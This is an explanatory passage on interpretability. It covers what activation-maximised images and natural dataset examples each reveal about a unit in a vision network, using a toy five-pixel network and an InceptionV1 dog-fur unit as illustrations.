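The same work also proves that, for neural networks in general, knowing which inputs give the highest and lowest responses isn't enough to predict the response to another input, or even to be sure whether it will be nearer the top or the bottom of the range. The five-pixel network shows the difficulty of relying on a single maximum. Its optimised image [0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0] is also the best input for an ordinary filter with the weights [1, −1, 1, −1, 0], and both give a response of 2. But for [0,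 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5], the network gives 2 and the ordinary filter gives −1.5.

This result concerns guarantees, so optimised images may still often be informative in practice. *Don't trust your eyes* accepts that they are useful for exploring a network but advises against using them to confirm a hypothesis. Responding to the human experiments, Fel and colleagues attribute the poor results to unrealistic images and to using optimised images without other methods. They concede that a realistic image isn't necessarily a good explanation. If a network relies on something that rarely appears in photographs, forcing the image to look natural could hide it.

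### What each kind of image adds

Natural examples show which inputs in a given dataset activate a unit, from weakly to strongly. They also include whatever usually accompanies the pattern the unit responds to. Suppose that, in a collection of black-and-white inputs to the five-pixel network, the pattern 1010 always appears with a white fifth pixel. The top example is then 10101, and nothing in the collection shows that the last pixel is irrelevant. Activation maximisation starting from 10101 turns that pixel grey, because its weight in the effective filter is zero.

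An optimised image can separate what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies that cause. This is less reliable in a large network, where regularisation affects what appears and the image may include things the unit doesn't need. Covering parts of a real photograph can then test whether the unit depends on the features that the optimised image shows.

*Feature Visualization* describes an InceptionV1 unit for which a single optimised image looked like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes and downward curves. A more diverse set of optimised images included some without eyes and one with upward curves, which suggested that the unit responded mostly to fur texture. The natural examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled a dog's coat.
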